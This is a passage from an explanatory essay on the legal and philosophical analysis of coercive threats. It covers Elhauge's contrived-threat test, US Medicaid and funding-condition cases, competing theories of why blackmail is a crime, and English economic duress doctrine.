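| M > C > T (contrived threat) | They work for $50 | The company keeps C, which it prefers to M |
| M > T > C (uncontrived warning) | They leave | Both sides get T, which both rank below M |

The actual fishermen belong in the top row, because stopping would have cost them their wages and the fare home. Elhauge moves them to the bottom row by imagining that another firm in Alaska offers them $90. If the courts wouldn't enforce a rise to $100, the fishermen would leave for the other firm, and the company would have no crew.

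The benefit to the fishermen is less obvious, since a ban on contrived threats denies them their pay rise. Elhauge answers that they gain before the voyage, because without a ban, a company that expects this sort of demand will offer worse terms in San Francisco or won't build the cannery that makes their labour valuable. The company could also make contrived threats against them. And some threats fail, in which case the two sides either end up with T or have quarrelled for nothing.

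A ban needn't prevent changes that are worth making. Suppose the fishermen want to go home a week early, which is worth $40 to them and would cost the company $25. They can buy the change for any price in between, and both sides will be better off than under C.

In the formal proof, Elhauge considers changes that lower or raise the parties' combined gain. The fishermen's pay rise does neither, since the company loses exactly what they gain. The conclusion still holds, because blocking a pure transfer doesn't reduce the combined gain, and a company that fears such a transfer will still invest less.

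The size of the demand is a bigger complication. Suppose the fishermen have the $90 offer and demand $150. They would leave if they couldn't ask for more money, so by definition they are giving a warning. But Elhauge treats an excessive demand like this as contrived, because a smaller rise would have kept them. That seems sensible, but it means a court also has to work out the least they would have accepted to stay.

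### Threats that are both credible and contrived

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2004), in *The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats*, argue that courts should enforce an agreement made under a threat to stop dealing if the threat was credible. Their reason is very similar to Elhauge's for allowing warnings. If the supplier really will stop dealing, a court that refuses to enforce the new price leaves the customer with no supplies, which she likes even less than paying that price.

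Elhauge objects that tests of a threat's credibility ask what the threatener would do after making the threat, when having made it may be his only reason to carry it out. Fishermen can gain by starting a strike even if striking for the whole season would lose them money. The company loses money each day of the strike and can expect to lose more the next day, so it will probably give in soon, and the fishermen only have to hold out until then. Their threat is credible each day, but they wouldn't have stopped work for even one day if they couldn't have demanded anything.

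A threatener may also carry out a threat at a loss to himself so that people believe his next one. This makes the credibility test circular. If courts enforce the agreements he obtains, his reputation is valuable, so his threats are credible and the test supports enforcement. If courts refuse, his reputation is worthless, so his threats aren't credible and the test supports refusal. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar recognise the problem, but a court can't use their test to choose between the two rules.

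Other threateners incur costs on purpose. A firm might take on debt so that it couldn't pay damages for breaking a contract, which makes its threat to break the contract more believable. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar make an exception for such cases. Elhauge doesn't need one, because the firm wouldn't have taken on the debt if it couldn't threaten anybody.

In *Credible Coercion* (2004), Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar accept that legal relief can help victims if it deters people from making threats. Much therefore depends on whether threateners know the law. Those who know that they can't keep their gains have little reason to make a threat. Those who don't know will take the deal and lose it in court, which doesn't hurt the victim either. Relief can hurt the victim when the threatener learns that the deal is worthless only after he has staked his pride or reputation on carrying out the threat.

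### The photographers again

The photographer's threat is credible in all three cases, and the tests give these results:

| Case | Schelling | Credibility test | Elhauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALE | Warning | Enforce | Warning |
| COSTLY | Threat | Enforce | Contrived threat |
| SOUGHT | Warning | Enforce, unless the exception for deliberate costs applies | Contrived threat |

Schelling's and Elhauge's tests disagree only about SOUGHT. When the photographer calls, the magazine's 20 already gives him a reason to publish, so he is giving a warning on Schelling's test. But he wouldn't have spent 25 on the picture to earn 20 if nobody could sell silence, so he is making a threat on Elhauge's. The subject's baseline is −100 if we remove only the photographer's call, and 0 if we remove the possibility of selling silence, because then there would be no picture. If the picture had cost him 15, he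 would have taken it for the magazine's money alone, and his proposal would be a warning on both tests.

(These verdicts don't settle whether the payments should be legal. Elhauge would prohibit even the deal in SALE, because it keeps information from third parties.)

### Medicaid and the states

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 expanded Medicaid, the joint federal and state health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A state that refused the expansion risked losing its existing Medicaid money as well as the new money. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), seven Supreme Court justices held that this was coercive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026), it is still the only case in which the Court has struck down a funding condition as coercive.

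Chief Justice Roberts emphasised how much the states would lose. Federal Medicaid money made up over 10 per cent of a typical state's budget. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court had let Congress withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, but the money was less than half a per cent of South Dakota's budget.

For Elhauge, these percentages show only whether a state had a reasonable alternative to agreeing. A threat must also be contrived to be coercive, and that depends on what Congress preferred:

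| Threat | Congress's ranking | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Take away existing Medicaid money | Expansion > existing Medicaid > no Medicaid | Contrived threat |
| Withhold the new money | Expansion > existing Medicaid > new money without expansion | Warning |

If Congress couldn't have tied the old Medicaid money to the expansion, it would have kept paying that money anyway. Elhauge's evidence is that Congress made no move to abolish Medicaid after the ruling, even though it had become more conservative. But Congress was offering the new money only to get the expansion, and the Court let it withhold that money from states that refused.

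Justice Ginsburg objected that Congress could lawfully have repealed Medicaid and then offered the states a larger programme. Elhauge replies that the repeal would also be a contrived threat if Congress passed it only to make states accept the replacement. The government argued that the expansion was generous enough to leave the states better off. But states that believed this would have accepted it without a threat, and a year after the ruling, fourteen states had rejected it.

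It isn't clear how far the Court was using Elhauge's test. Roberts agreed with the states that the threat's only purpose was to force them to sign up, which Elhauge takes as a finding that it was contrived. But Roberts also objected that Congress was surprising the states with what amounted to a new programme. The Congressional Research Service explains that lower courts now ask whether a condition changes an existing programme in degree or in kind, whether it puts independent grants at risk, and how much of the budget is at stake. The question about independent grants is closest to Elhauge's test, since a government rarely has any reason to cut an unrelated programme except to force agreement.

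Elhauge applies the same reasoning to private people who must give up a constitutional right in order to receive a benefit. If the government would rather pay nothing than pay without the condition, the condition gives them an extra option. If it would have paid anyway, denying them the money works like a fine for using the right. In 2013, for example, the Court held that Congress couldn't deny HIV/AIDS funding to groups that refused to oppose prostitution, although it could stop them from spending the money on campaigns to legalise prostitution. Congress wanted to fund HIV/AIDS work in any case, but not the campaigns.

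### Funding conditions in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has attached many new conditions to federal money, and *The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions* (2026) counts scores of lawsuits over its use of conditions. Courts have often decided these cases without asking whether a threat was coercive. In *County of King v. Turner* (2026), a federal appeals court held that the housing department's conditions on homelessness grants conflicted with the statute that created the grants. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes a similar ruling that Congress hadn't authorised the immigration conditions on transport grants, and that these conditions had nothing to do with roads and bridges.

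A federal judge did rule on coercion in *State of Illinois v. Federal Emergency Management Agency* (Smith, 2025), a case about disaster and security grants. The Department of Homeland Security had required states to help enforce immigration law or risk losing all the grants it administers. The judge found this coercive because the states relied on billions of dollars a year that they couldn't replace. He didn't base the finding on what the department would have done if it couldn't impose the conditions.

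The facts in his opinion point both ways on that. During the case, the department said that the conditions would not apply to forty of the grant programmes, which suggests that it was willing to fund those programmes without them. But the conditions followed an executive order to keep federal money from "sanctuary" jurisdictions, places that limit their help with immigration enforcement. If the administration really preferred paying them nothing to paying them unconditionally, it was giving a warning on Elhauge's test, however badly they needed the money. (If it had no legal power to withhold the money, the withholding would be unlawful anyway, and no test of coercion would be necessary.)

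In a later post, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) called the finding of coercion "more debatable" than the rest of the ruling, because some states probably depend on disaster aid more than others. This objection is also about the size of the loss.

### Elhauge against Nozick

Elhauge would drop the moral half of Nozick's baseline and keep only the predicted course of events. Nozick doesn't define what morality requires, so courts would have to decide that. The moral half also changes the verdict only when the proposer would otherwise have done the immoral thing, which is when banning the proposal does harm. If the boatman would otherwise have rowed on, and he knows that no court will enforce the swimmer's promise to pay, the swimmer drowns. Elhauge would instead increase the penalty for the immoral act itself.

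Elhauge also complains that Nozick's baseline is sometimes what would have happened without the threat and sometimes what the recipient expected before hearing it. Nearly everyone who signs a contract expects the other side to perform. If expectation were the baseline, even a supplier who honestly warns that he is about to go bankrupt would be threatening his customer.

Elhauge's test gives some of the verdicts that people want from a moral baseline. Ordinary predictive baselines have trouble with kickbacks when every public pharmacist demands one. But if nobody could demand a kickback, the pharmacists would presumably do their jobs, so the test counts their threats as contrived. The test doesn't give the moral baseline's verdict in Nozick's slave case, because the owner was going to beat the slave anyway.

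A defender of moral baselines can reply that Elhauge relies on one too. The test applies only to lawful acts, so it depends on legal rules about what people owe each other, which must be settled before asking what would have happened without the threat. In the argument about constitutional rights, Elhauge also relies on a judgment about entitlement rather than a prediction, saying that the citizen's loss exceeds the government's gain "by definition" because the Constitution gives the choice to the citizen.

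The defender can also point to contrived threats that seem proper. Bayern (2015), in *The Limitations of Economic Reasoning in Analyzing Duress*, gives two examples against a closely related test, which condemns threats to do things that would benefit the threatener only by extracting value from someone else. One is a union's threat to strike. Workers who couldn't make demands would usually have no reason to give up their wages, so the threat is contrived. The other is a threat to bring a valid lawsuit that would cost more than it could win. If a woman is owed $500 and suing would cost her $800, she would sue only to get a settlement, yet it would be odd to let the debtor undo that settlement for duress. A moral baseline handles this case easily because he owes her the money. Elhauge could answer that the law gives people a right to strike and to sue, but that answer depends on their rights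 rather than on what they would have done.

### Proving what would have happened

Bayern also doubts that courts could apply such a test. Suppose a man tells his neighbour that he is going to plant trees she doesn't want, and she pays him not to. A court would have to find out whether he wanted the trees, and he can always say that he did. Even if he didn't, he might have planted them out of spite, with no prospect of payment. Or suppose a dry cleaner uses a toxic solvent, and an environmentalist tells him to sell her his shop for $50,000 or she will open a cheaper one across the street and run it at no profit until he closes. She may want a bargain, or she may be willing to work for nothing to get rid of the solvent.

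Elhauge replies that a difficult factual question is better than an empty standard, and that contract law already makes the question easier. Courts look for an objective reason to carry out the threat, such as higher costs or a better offer. They give no weight to anger, because people can fake it or work it up on purpose. As a result, they sometimes treat an honest warning as a threat. They also usually require that the threatened act would leave the victim significantly worse off, which keeps small disputes out of court. Elhauge uses this requirement to explain why half a per cent of a state's budget isn't enough.

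The test is harder to apply to plea bargaining. A prosecutor who brings extra charges to get a guilty plea, like the prosecutor with a weak case in Zimmerman's example, is making a contrived threat. But prosecutors usually choose charges knowing that they may bargain over them, so there is little evidence of what they would charge if they couldn't bargain. A court can be suspicious when a prosecutor adds charges after the defendant refuses to plead guilty, but it has much less evidence if she announces the heavier charges before negotiations begin.

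## Blackmail: why threatening a lawful act can be a crime

Under both Schelling's test and Elhauge's, the photographer with a magazine waiting is only giving a warning. New York could still prosecute him if the picture would expose its subject to ridicule. He is free to publish a true picture and to ask her for money, but demanding money for not publishing is a crime.

Threatening a lawful act can be a crime, which legal theorists call the paradox of blackmail. Katz (1993), in *Blackmail and Other Forms of Arm-Twisting*, illustrates it with a busybody who tells a philanderer to pay $10,000 or his wife will hear about his affairs. The busybody would commit no crime by telling the wife, by threatening to tell her without mentioning money, or by asking for money without mentioning her. He would still be a blackmailer if he asked for sex instead of money. Katz thinks a threat that involves no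 secret may also be blackmail, such as demanding $10,000 for not giving someone's reckless teenage daughter a motorcycle.

Two lawful acts can make a crime when combined, and this isn't strange in itself. The philosopher Michael Clark points out that people may be drunk and may be in charge of a car, but not both at once. Drunkenness makes driving dangerous, though, whereas the busybody's demand gives the philanderer a way to avoid the harm of disclosure. Levy (2007), in *The Solution to the Real Blackmail Paradox*, therefore describes the paradox as a conflict between a strong intuition that blackmail should be a crime and strong arguments that it should be legal because disclosure is legal.

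### A baseline of legal rights

Katz explains why blackmail is harder to condemn than robbery by comparing what the robber and the blackmailer sell. A robber takes money for sparing his victim's life, which wasn't his to sell. A busybody who demands money from a philanderer to keep quiet about his affair seems to be selling something he does own, the freedom to talk to the philanderer's wife.

The same contrast appears if we set n, the subject's baseline, at what she would have if the photographer did everything the law requires of him. Assume that the law lets him publish. Then n is −100, the same as what she gets if she refuses, so he is making her an offer. She has no legal right to be spared publication in any of the three cases, so this holds whether a magazine will pay him 20 (SALE), publishing would cost him 5 (COSTLY), or he spent 25 on the picture only because subjects pay for silence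 (SOUGHT).

A moral baseline solves part of the puzzle. *Blackmail* (Berman 2011) compares telling a wife about her husband's affair with revealing that a man is gay when he has told only a few friends. Both are generally lawful, but most people would say that outing the man wrongs him. On a moral baseline, demanding money not to out him is therefore a threat. That still leaves the question of why the law punishes the demand and not the outing. Two plausible reasons are that free speech protects disclosure better than it protects selling silence, and that a blackmailer can repeat the demand.

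The affair is a harder case, because many people think it is permissible to tell the wife. Joel Feinberg concluded that this kind of blackmail should be legal. He thought the state could punish threats to commit a tort (a civil wrong), and that outing someone should count as a tort. But he thought an outsider who learns of an affair often has no duty to reveal or conceal it. Most of the theories below are attempts to avoid his conclusion.

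### How statutes define the offence

The New York statutes that Levy quotes divide blackmail between two offences. You commit larceny by extortion if you obtain property by making someone fear that you will accuse a person of a crime or expose a secret that would subject a person to "hatred, contempt or ridicule." You commit coercion if you use the same fear to make someone do, or not do, something she has a right to decide for herself. It doesn't matter whether the embarrassing fact is true.

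The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, has a similar pair of offences. It also gives a defence to people who threaten to report a crime and honestly claim the money as compensation for the harm it caused. A shopkeeper can therefore tell a thief to pay for what he stole or face the police.

All of these definitions apply regardless of how the blackmailer got his information or whether he would have revealed it anyway, so they cover all three photographers if the picture is embarrassing enough.

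### Other people's leverage

James Lindgren argued in 1984 that a blackmailer bargains with someone else's leverage. The philanderer pays because of what his wife might do, and a criminal because of what the state might do. The blackmailer has no stake in either dispute, yet he profits by settling it. This account fits the central cases well and explains why the wife herself may use the affair to get better terms in a divorce.

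It fits less well when no third party has a claim. In an example from Berman, Nazis threaten to march through Skokie, a town with many Holocaust survivors, unless the residents pay them to stay away. The Nazis are using their own right to march. The man with the motorcycle isn't using anyone else's claim either.

Lindgren also has to explain why it is wrong to use the wife's leverage. If the leverage belongs to her, someone who learns of the affair and keeps quiet for free wastes it, which helps her no more than selling it would. Yet few people would want to prosecute him for keeping quiet. Lindgren has conceded that the moral basis of his theory is unclear.

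### Waste and other bad effects

Douglas Ginsburg and Paul Shechtman argued that blackmail wastes resources, and the economist Ronald Coase endorsed their argument. They imagine a blackmailer who spends $200 finding a secret and then charges $300 to keep it. The $200 is wasted, because he uncovers the secret only to keep it hidden. The SOUGHT photographer wastes resources in the same way. He gains 5 and the subject loses 30, so together they are 25 worse off than if he had stayed at home.

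In SALE and COSTLY, the photographer took the picture by chance, so her payment is a pure transfer. Ginsburg and Shechtman reply that a blackmailer who found his secret by accident would still have to spend money to reveal it, which makes sense only as an investment in future blackmail. That could describe the COSTLY photographer, who would lose 5 by publishing. But Berman points out that revealing a secret usually costs almost nothing, that some people would do it out of spite, and that a reputation for carrying out threats is useful in legitimate business too. Ginsburg and Shechtman's reply doesn't apply to SALE, where publishing would earn the photographer 20.

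Even if blackmail is wasteful, the state might not need criminal law to discourage it. Joseph Isenbergh suggests that courts could refuse to enforce most agreements to keep a secret. Victims wouldn't pay much for a promise that the blackmailer could break freely. Making blackmail a crime may even help blackmailers. A blackmailer who has taken money risks prison if the story comes out, so his victim has more reason to trust him. A model by Fernando Gómez and Juan-José Ganuza gives some support to criminal penalties, but it assumes that victims can sue to recover their money at no cost, which Berman doubts.

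Richard Epstein worried that blackmail would lead to other crimes. He imagined a company, Blackmail, Inc., that would advertise for secrets, push its victims to find the money by any means, and coach them in deceiving their families. Katz notes that a similar business existed in late nineteenth-century Paris, a newspaper that collected scandals about rich people and charged them to keep the stories out of print. But some victims aren't deceiving anybody. A man who keeps quiet about wetting the bed, a recurring example in this literature, defrauds no one. And although some victims might steal to pay a blackmailer, some people also steal to buy jewellery, and we don't ban jewellery for that reason.

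### What the demand does to the victim

Other theorists look for the harm in the demand itself. Levy argues that blackmail, like stalking and harassment, should be a crime because it is likely to cause great fear and anxiety, usually on purpose. Disclosure can also cause distress, but he thinks we tolerate that for the sake of free speech, which does not protect selling silence. George Fletcher emphasises the blackmailer's lasting power over the victim, who never knows when the blackmailer will return.

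Some victims have little reason to fear a second demand. Berman imagines a judicial nominee who once smoked marijuana and won't mind people knowing after the confirmation vote. The night before the vote, someone demands $10,000 to keep quiet. The nominee can pay, confident that the secret will be worthless in a day, but most people would still call this blackmail. Levy can say that one anxious night is enough, though the fear seems slight compared with the loss of $10,000.

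Katz focuses on that loss. He imagines two burglars who threaten to beat a man unless he gives them the combination to his safe, which contains cheap family jewellery. The man would rather be beaten than lose it. One burglar beats him, and the other finds the combination and takes the jewellery. The law would punish the beating more severely, although the victim preferred it. Katz infers that we should judge a wrongdoer by what he did, not by how the victim ranked the alternatives. Taking $10,000 can therefore be a serious wrong even if the philanderer would rather lose the money than have his wife find out.

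But both burglars gave their victim a choice between two wrongs. Lindgren objects that Katz assumes disclosure is wrong too, if only slightly. If it isn't wrong for the busybody to tell the wife, we still need a reason to call the payment a theft rather than a purchase.

### The demand as evidence

Michael Gorr tried to supply that reason by arguing that the busybody ought either to tell the wife or to keep quiet, even if we can't work out which. If he ought to keep quiet, he is threatening to do wrong, and if he ought to tell, he is offering to do wrong for money. Scott Altman noticed that in the second case the busybody's silence wrongs the wife, so Gorr hasn't shown that blackmail wrongs the man who pays.

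Mitchell Berman's theory, which he first set out in *The Evidentiary Theory of Blackmail* (1998), gives us a reason to think that the busybody is threatening to wrong the husband. It has four steps:

1. Someone who knowingly harms another person must have thought seriously about it and must reasonably believe that he is justified.
2. Telling a wife about an affair is therefore often permissible, but it is wrong for a person who has no such belief.
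3. A person who is willing to sell his silence probably has no such belief. Working out whether the wife should know is hard, and he has little reason to do it if he is prepared to ignore the answer. The price he asks also shows that he expects disclosure to hurt the husband badly.
4. He is therefore probably threatening to do something that would be wrong for him to do, which is ordinary coercion.

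The theory originally concerned the blackmailer's motives. Berman now prefers to ask about the blackmailer's beliefs, because a man who tells the wife out of spite, but knows that he ought to tell her, may not wrong the husband.

COSTLY fits this theory well. The photographer would lose money by publishing, so he would probably be doing it to hurt the subject or to make his next threat more believable. SALE is less clear. Berman discusses a photographer who could sell a celebrity's picture to a tabloid for $1,000 and offers it to her at the same price. If publication is acceptable because celebrities have accepted that kind of exposure, his offer is no evidence of bad motives. Berman wouldn't make it a crime in any case, since it lets her outbid the tabloid. But the SALE photographer asks for 30 when the magazine would pay 20. Berman thinks the state could cap his price at 20, as it caps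 the prices of other monopolists. He has a monopoly over the subject because she can protect herself only by buying his pictures, while the magazine can print embarrassing pictures of someone else.

The theory also helps with what Sidney DeLong calls the second paradox of blackmail. If the philanderer goes to the busybody first and offers him money to keep quiet, the deal is generally legal. This makes sense on Berman's theory, because the busybody hasn't made a threat from which we could infer his beliefs. Levy thinks the deal should be a crime no matter who proposes it.

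Berman himself supplies the best counterexample. A close friend of the wife discovers the affair just as his child needs an emergency operation. He is convinced that she has a right to know, but after much agonising he asks the husband for the money. When the husband refuses, he tells her, and is partly relieved to do so. Here the evidence is misleading, and Berman accepts that telling her wasn't wrong. Yet the friend would be guilty under the statutes, whatever he believed. Berman can defend the statutes as a rough rule, like many criminal laws, that is right about most blackmailers, but that is a weaker justification than showing that every blackmailer wrongs his victim.

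### Intending harm

Wendy Gordon looks at why the blackmailer makes his threat, whereas Berman asks what he would be thinking if he carried it out. She draws on the doctrine of double effect, which treats intended harm as worse than harm that is merely foreseen. A journalist may foresee that a story will hurt its subject but publish it to inform readers. A blackmailer instead uses the prospect of harm to get money, and Gordon holds that any good side effects of his threat don't redeem it.

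A union that threatens to strike also uses the prospect of harm to get money. The photographer is legally entitled to publish, so the workers' entitlement to withdraw their labour does not by itself distinguish the two cases. It is also difficult to condemn one and excuse the other on the basis of their intentions alone.

In *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve*, Westen (2012) thinks this intuition about purpose explains why blackmail is still a crime, but doesn't justify it. He agrees that many cases aren't paradoxical, because the blackmailer threatens something that is already unlawful, even if it isn't a crime. The paradoxical cases include a threat to reveal a celebrity's adultery. Westen argues that we condemn these threats because we think a person is culpable when his purpose is to inflict harm, even if he reasonably believes the harm is the lesser evil. He regards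 this as a misuse of ideas about purpose and motive that are valid elsewhere, and expects the paradox to last until lawmakers agree. If he is right, Gordon describes the intuition accurately but gives no reason to follow it.

### Contrived threats and third parties

Elhauge argues that different kinds of blackmail can be wrong for different reasons. Some blackmailers make contrived threats, as in COSTLY and SOUGHT. Banning these threats protects the people threatened and keeps nothing from the public, which wouldn't have seen the pictures anyway. Other blackmailers give warnings about what they already plan to do. If an investigative reporter who was going to publish a story sells his silence instead, he and the story's subject can both be better off, but his readers lose the story.

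Elhauge argues that earlier theories each explain about half of the law. Theories about third parties can't explain the ban on contrived threats, which don't change what third parties learn. Theories about harm to the victim can't explain the ban on warnings, which leave the victim better off.

How much this justifies depends on the secret. If it is a crime, Elhauge thinks the public's interest in knowing outweighs what the two parties gain by hiding it. If it is only embarrassing, the public's interest is weaker, and general contract law leaves the question to other rules. Suppose the SALE picture shows that the subject wets the bed. The magazine would have published it, so the threat isn't contrived, and readers have no serious claim to see it. Elhauge's reasons for a ban don't seem to apply, but the statutes still cover the threat. Elhauge suggests that legislators left out an exception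 because courts would often mistake contrived threats for warnings. The same reasoning may explain why nobody prosecutes people who settle a lawsuit for money and promise confidentiality, since the litigants have usually collected the evidence already and dislike each other enough to reveal it.

Altman, who uses a baseline much like Elhauge's, raises a more general problem. Berman describes a man taking an old lawnmower to the dump when a collector walks by. He would happily give it to the collector if he couldn't sell it, but he can, so he asks for $100. His threat to throw it away is contrived, yet he does nothing wrong. Elhauge accepts that the test doesn't help in ordinary haggling like this, because the buyer is making a contrived threat too, since he would pay more if he couldn't hold out for less. But the subject in COSTLY would also pay more than 30 if she had to. To distinguish her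 case from the collector's, we seem to need a view about what people may charge for.

### The case for legalising blackmail

The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard thought that blackmail would be legal in a free society, because the blackmailer sells a service, keeping quiet, and doesn't threaten anyone's person or property. Walter Block has defended this view in many papers. He reserves the word "extortion" for threats to do something that should itself be illegal, and holds that combining two rightful acts can't produce a wrongful one. He compares the blackmailer to a baker who won't hand over bread until the customer pays.

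Berman agrees that blackmail should be legal if the state may punish only violations of person and property, but most theorists of criminal law reject that premise. The comparison with the baker also fails on a moral baseline when the threatened disclosure would wrong the victim, because the baker wrongs nobody by keeping his bread.

Russell Christopher argues that the law can avoid a contradiction only by making blackmail legal. He imagines someone who demands money for not making a blackmail threat, and asks whether the law should punish this more than blackmail, less, or equally. He finds good reasons for each of these incompatible answers. Berman replies, in *Meta-Blackmail and the Evidentiary Theory* (2006), that there is no contradiction because the answer can vary from case to case. A threat to blackmail someone in ten years is more remote than blackmail, and so less serious, but a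 threat to blackmail him immediately is practically the same as blackmail.

Nozick, another libertarian, disagreed with Rothbard. He called a payment for silence "unproductive" because the victim gets nothing she wouldn't have had if the blackmailer didn't exist. His baseline is the world without the proposer, and it has the usual problem of covering too many cases. As Katz says, an Olympic silver medallist would also be better off if the winner had never existed.

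Dominiak and Wysocki (2025), in *Libertarianism and the Paradox of Blackmail*, use fraud, which Rothbard himself recognised as a crime, to show that two lawful acts can be criminal when combined. Libertarians think people may lie and may sell things, but may not sell a box of scrap metal by saying it contains a radio. Dominiak and Wysocki argue that a blackmailer commits fraud if he takes money for his silence when he never intended to talk. They don't claim that this covers every case of blackmail.

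Their account covers none of the three photographers, who would all publish if the subject refused. Under it, a man who would ruin someone at a loss to himself is not guilty, but one who would have backed down is. A referee objected that a bluffer could escape guilt by making himself intend to carry out his threat. They answer that people can't decide to intend something they have no reason to do. But Schelling's threateners give themselves a reason, for example by staking their reputation on the threat. A blackmailer who did this would no longer be committing fraud, even though his victim would be in more danger.

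### Keeping, moving or replacing the baseline

The accounts differ in what they do with the baseline of legal rights, and so in which photographers they condemn:

| Basis of the account | Treatment of the baseline | SALE | COSTLY | SOUGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal rights alone | Keeps it | No | No | No |
| Rights and fraud | Keeps it, but forbids bluffing | No | No | No |
| Duties not to disclose | Moves it to what he owes her | If publishing wrongs her | If publishing wrongs her | If publishing wrongs her |
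| The blackmailer's probable beliefs | Moves it to what he owes her, given what he believes | Unclear | Probably | Unclear |
| Contrived threats and third-party harm | Moves it to a world without threats, and adds harm to others | If the public's interest is strong enough | Yes | Yes |
| Other people's leverage | Replaces it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wasted resources | Replaces it | No | Disputed | Yes |

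Gordon also replaces the baseline, with the blackmailer's purpose in making the threat.

An account that replaces the baseline may still justify a ban, but it makes it harder to explain why the subject should get her 30 back. She is the obvious person to compensate if the photographer threatened to leave her worse off than she was entitled to be, but not if his offence was to waste resources or to sell leverage that belonged to the public.

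## Economic duress and illegitimate pressure in contract law

Someone who has paid or signed under pressure usually wants to undo the deal more than she wants to send the other party to prison. In English contract law, she can try to undo it by claiming duress. If she succeeds, she can rescind the contract, which frees both sides from having to perform it.

Until the 1970s, English judges set aside contracts for duress only when someone had used or threatened violence. They then began to accept that a threat to a company's finances could be enough. In *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), the UK Supreme Court set out three elements of economic duress:

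1. The pressure was illegitimate.
2. It was a significant cause of the victim's decision to agree.
3. The victim had no reasonable alternative to giving in.

The requirements about causation and alternatives concern the victim's choice between accepting (a) and refusing (b). They rule out claims by a company that would have signed anyway or could easily have bought what it needed elsewhere. But many ordinary customers also sign because they have no good alternative, so judges need the illegitimacy requirement to distinguish duress from hard bargaining. Lord Diplock explained in 1982 that the victim of economic duress knows what she is agreeing to, but can revoke her consent because of how the other side obtained it. A judge needs a baseline to decide whether the pressure was illegitimate.

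### Unlawful and lawful threats

Suppose a supplier has contracted to sell a manufacturer, for £100,000, parts that are worth £200,000 to her. A week before delivery, he says he will deliver them only if she pays £130,000. She gains £70,000 if she pays, but if she refuses, she gains nothing for now and her factory stands idle while she sues him.

The baseline here is her existing contractual rights. She was entitled to the parts at the agreed price, so n is £100,000 and the supplier is making a threat (n > a > b). If they had no contract, n would be zero and the same words would be an offer.

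A threat to break a contract is the easier case because the judge can find the baseline in a document that both parties signed. Threats to commit a tort are similar because the law already defines what people owe each other.

Now suppose the contract has ended and the supplier will sign a new one only at £130,000. He is free not to deal with her at all. If the baseline is still her contractual rights, his refusal leaves her no worse off than the baseline, so a threat to do something lawful could never be duress. A judge who wants to help her has to find another standard. The legal scholar Peter Birks thought the only one available was social morality, which would make judges "the arbiters of social evaluation."

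Paul Davies and William Day urged the Supreme Court to abolish "lawful act duress", arguing that courts had applied it so rarely that its loss would matter little. In 2005, the Court of Appeal of New South Wales had already confined duress to unlawful conduct.

The UK Supreme Court kept it. Lord Burrows pointed out that blackmailers often threaten lawful acts, and thought it would be very odd if the criminal law covered such threats and the law of duress did not. (He added that a judge shouldn't call a threat illegitimate because it is blackmail, since whether it is blackmail depends partly on whether the demand was warranted.)

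### Universe Tankships and the demand

In *Universe Tankships Inc. of Monrovia v International Transport Workers Federation* (1982), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, heard a dispute over a Liberian tanker called the *Universe Sentinel*. The union federation had "blacked" the ship at Milford Haven, meaning that it got workers to refuse to serve her, so she couldn't leave port. The owners paid what the federation asked, including a contribution to its welfare fund for seafarers ($6,480, according to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter), and then sued to get the contribution back.

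Blacking a ship could be a tort, but Parliament had protected unions that did it in the course of a trade dispute. Both sides accepted that the federation's demand would have been legitimate if it had concerned the crew's terms of employment. The Lords in *Universe Tankships* held, by three to two, that the contribution was unrelated to those terms, so the owners could recover it. Making a legitimate demand at the same time would not have helped the federation keep the money.

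The baseline in this case is the owners' legal rights, which depend on what the federation was demanding, even though the ship would have been stuck in port either way. If the federation had blacked the ship over wages, the owners would have had no right to her release, so refusing the demand would have left them at the baseline. Because it wanted money for the fund, they were entitled to have her sail, and refusing left them below the baseline.

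Lord Scarman, one of the two dissenters, extended the point to lawful threats. He quoted an earlier judge's remark about blackmail, that what a person has to justify is "not the threat, but the demand." But he wasn't deciding a case about a lawful threat, and he didn't say which demands are justified.

### A travel agent and an airline

Times Travel was a travel agent in Birmingham that sold almost nothing but flights to Pakistan on Pakistan International Airlines. The airline was the only one flying there direct from Britain. Several agents believed that it owed them commission, and some were suing. In September 2012 the airline acted as follows:

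- On 14 September it gave notice that it would end the agency at the end of October, and offered a new contract.
- On 17 September it cut the agent's fortnightly allocation of tickets from 300 to 60, which would soon have put the agent out of business.
- On 24 September the agent signed the new contract, in which it gave up all its claims to past commission.

The airline had earlier refused to let one of the agent's directors take the draft away to read and get legal advice. Its existing contract with the agent allowed it to end the agency and to cut the number of tickets it supplied.

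Times Travel later sued to undo the new contract and recover the commission. The trial judge, Warren J, found that the airline owed Times Travel most of the money, although it had genuinely believed that it owed nothing on the largest claim, worth about £1.2 million. He let Times Travel rescind the contract for duress. The Court of Appeal reversed this in 2019, holding that a lawful threat in support of a demand amounts to duress only if the person making the demand doesn't believe they are entitled to what they demand. A genuine belief protected the airline even if it was unreasonable.

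If the baseline is Times Travel's contractual rights, the airline was making an offer. Times Travel had no right to a new contract, so if it refused, it would lose the agency but keep its claim to the unpaid commission, which was all it was entitled to. The airline had broken the old contract by not paying the commission, but Times Travel accepted that this was not why it signed the new one.

Elhauge's test supports the opposite conclusion. It depends on whether the threatened act would have happened if nobody could have made a threat. Warren J found that the whole purpose of the notice was to make agents lose their accrued claims. If the airline couldn't have demanded a waiver, it would probably have had little reason to end an agency it was offering to renew.

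All five justices of the UK Supreme Court sided with the airline, but they disagreed about why.

### Lord Hodge and conscience

Lord Hodge, writing for four of the judges, held that a lawful threat is illegitimate only if the person making it has behaved in a morally reprehensible way. He took this standard from equity, a body of rules that English judges developed to stop people relying on their legal rights unconscionably. He found two circumstances in which courts had applied it.

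A threat to report or prosecute a crime can be illegitimate pressure. In *Williams v Bayley* (1866), a son forged his father's signature on promissory notes. The bank hinted that it would have the son prosecuted, which could have meant transportation for life, and the father agreed to pay the notes. The House of Lords released the father from the agreement. Courts also released a wife whose husband had misappropriated money, in 1904, and a family company, in 1937. In the company's case, one brother had signed a guarantee because he feared that the other's prosecution would kill their sick father.

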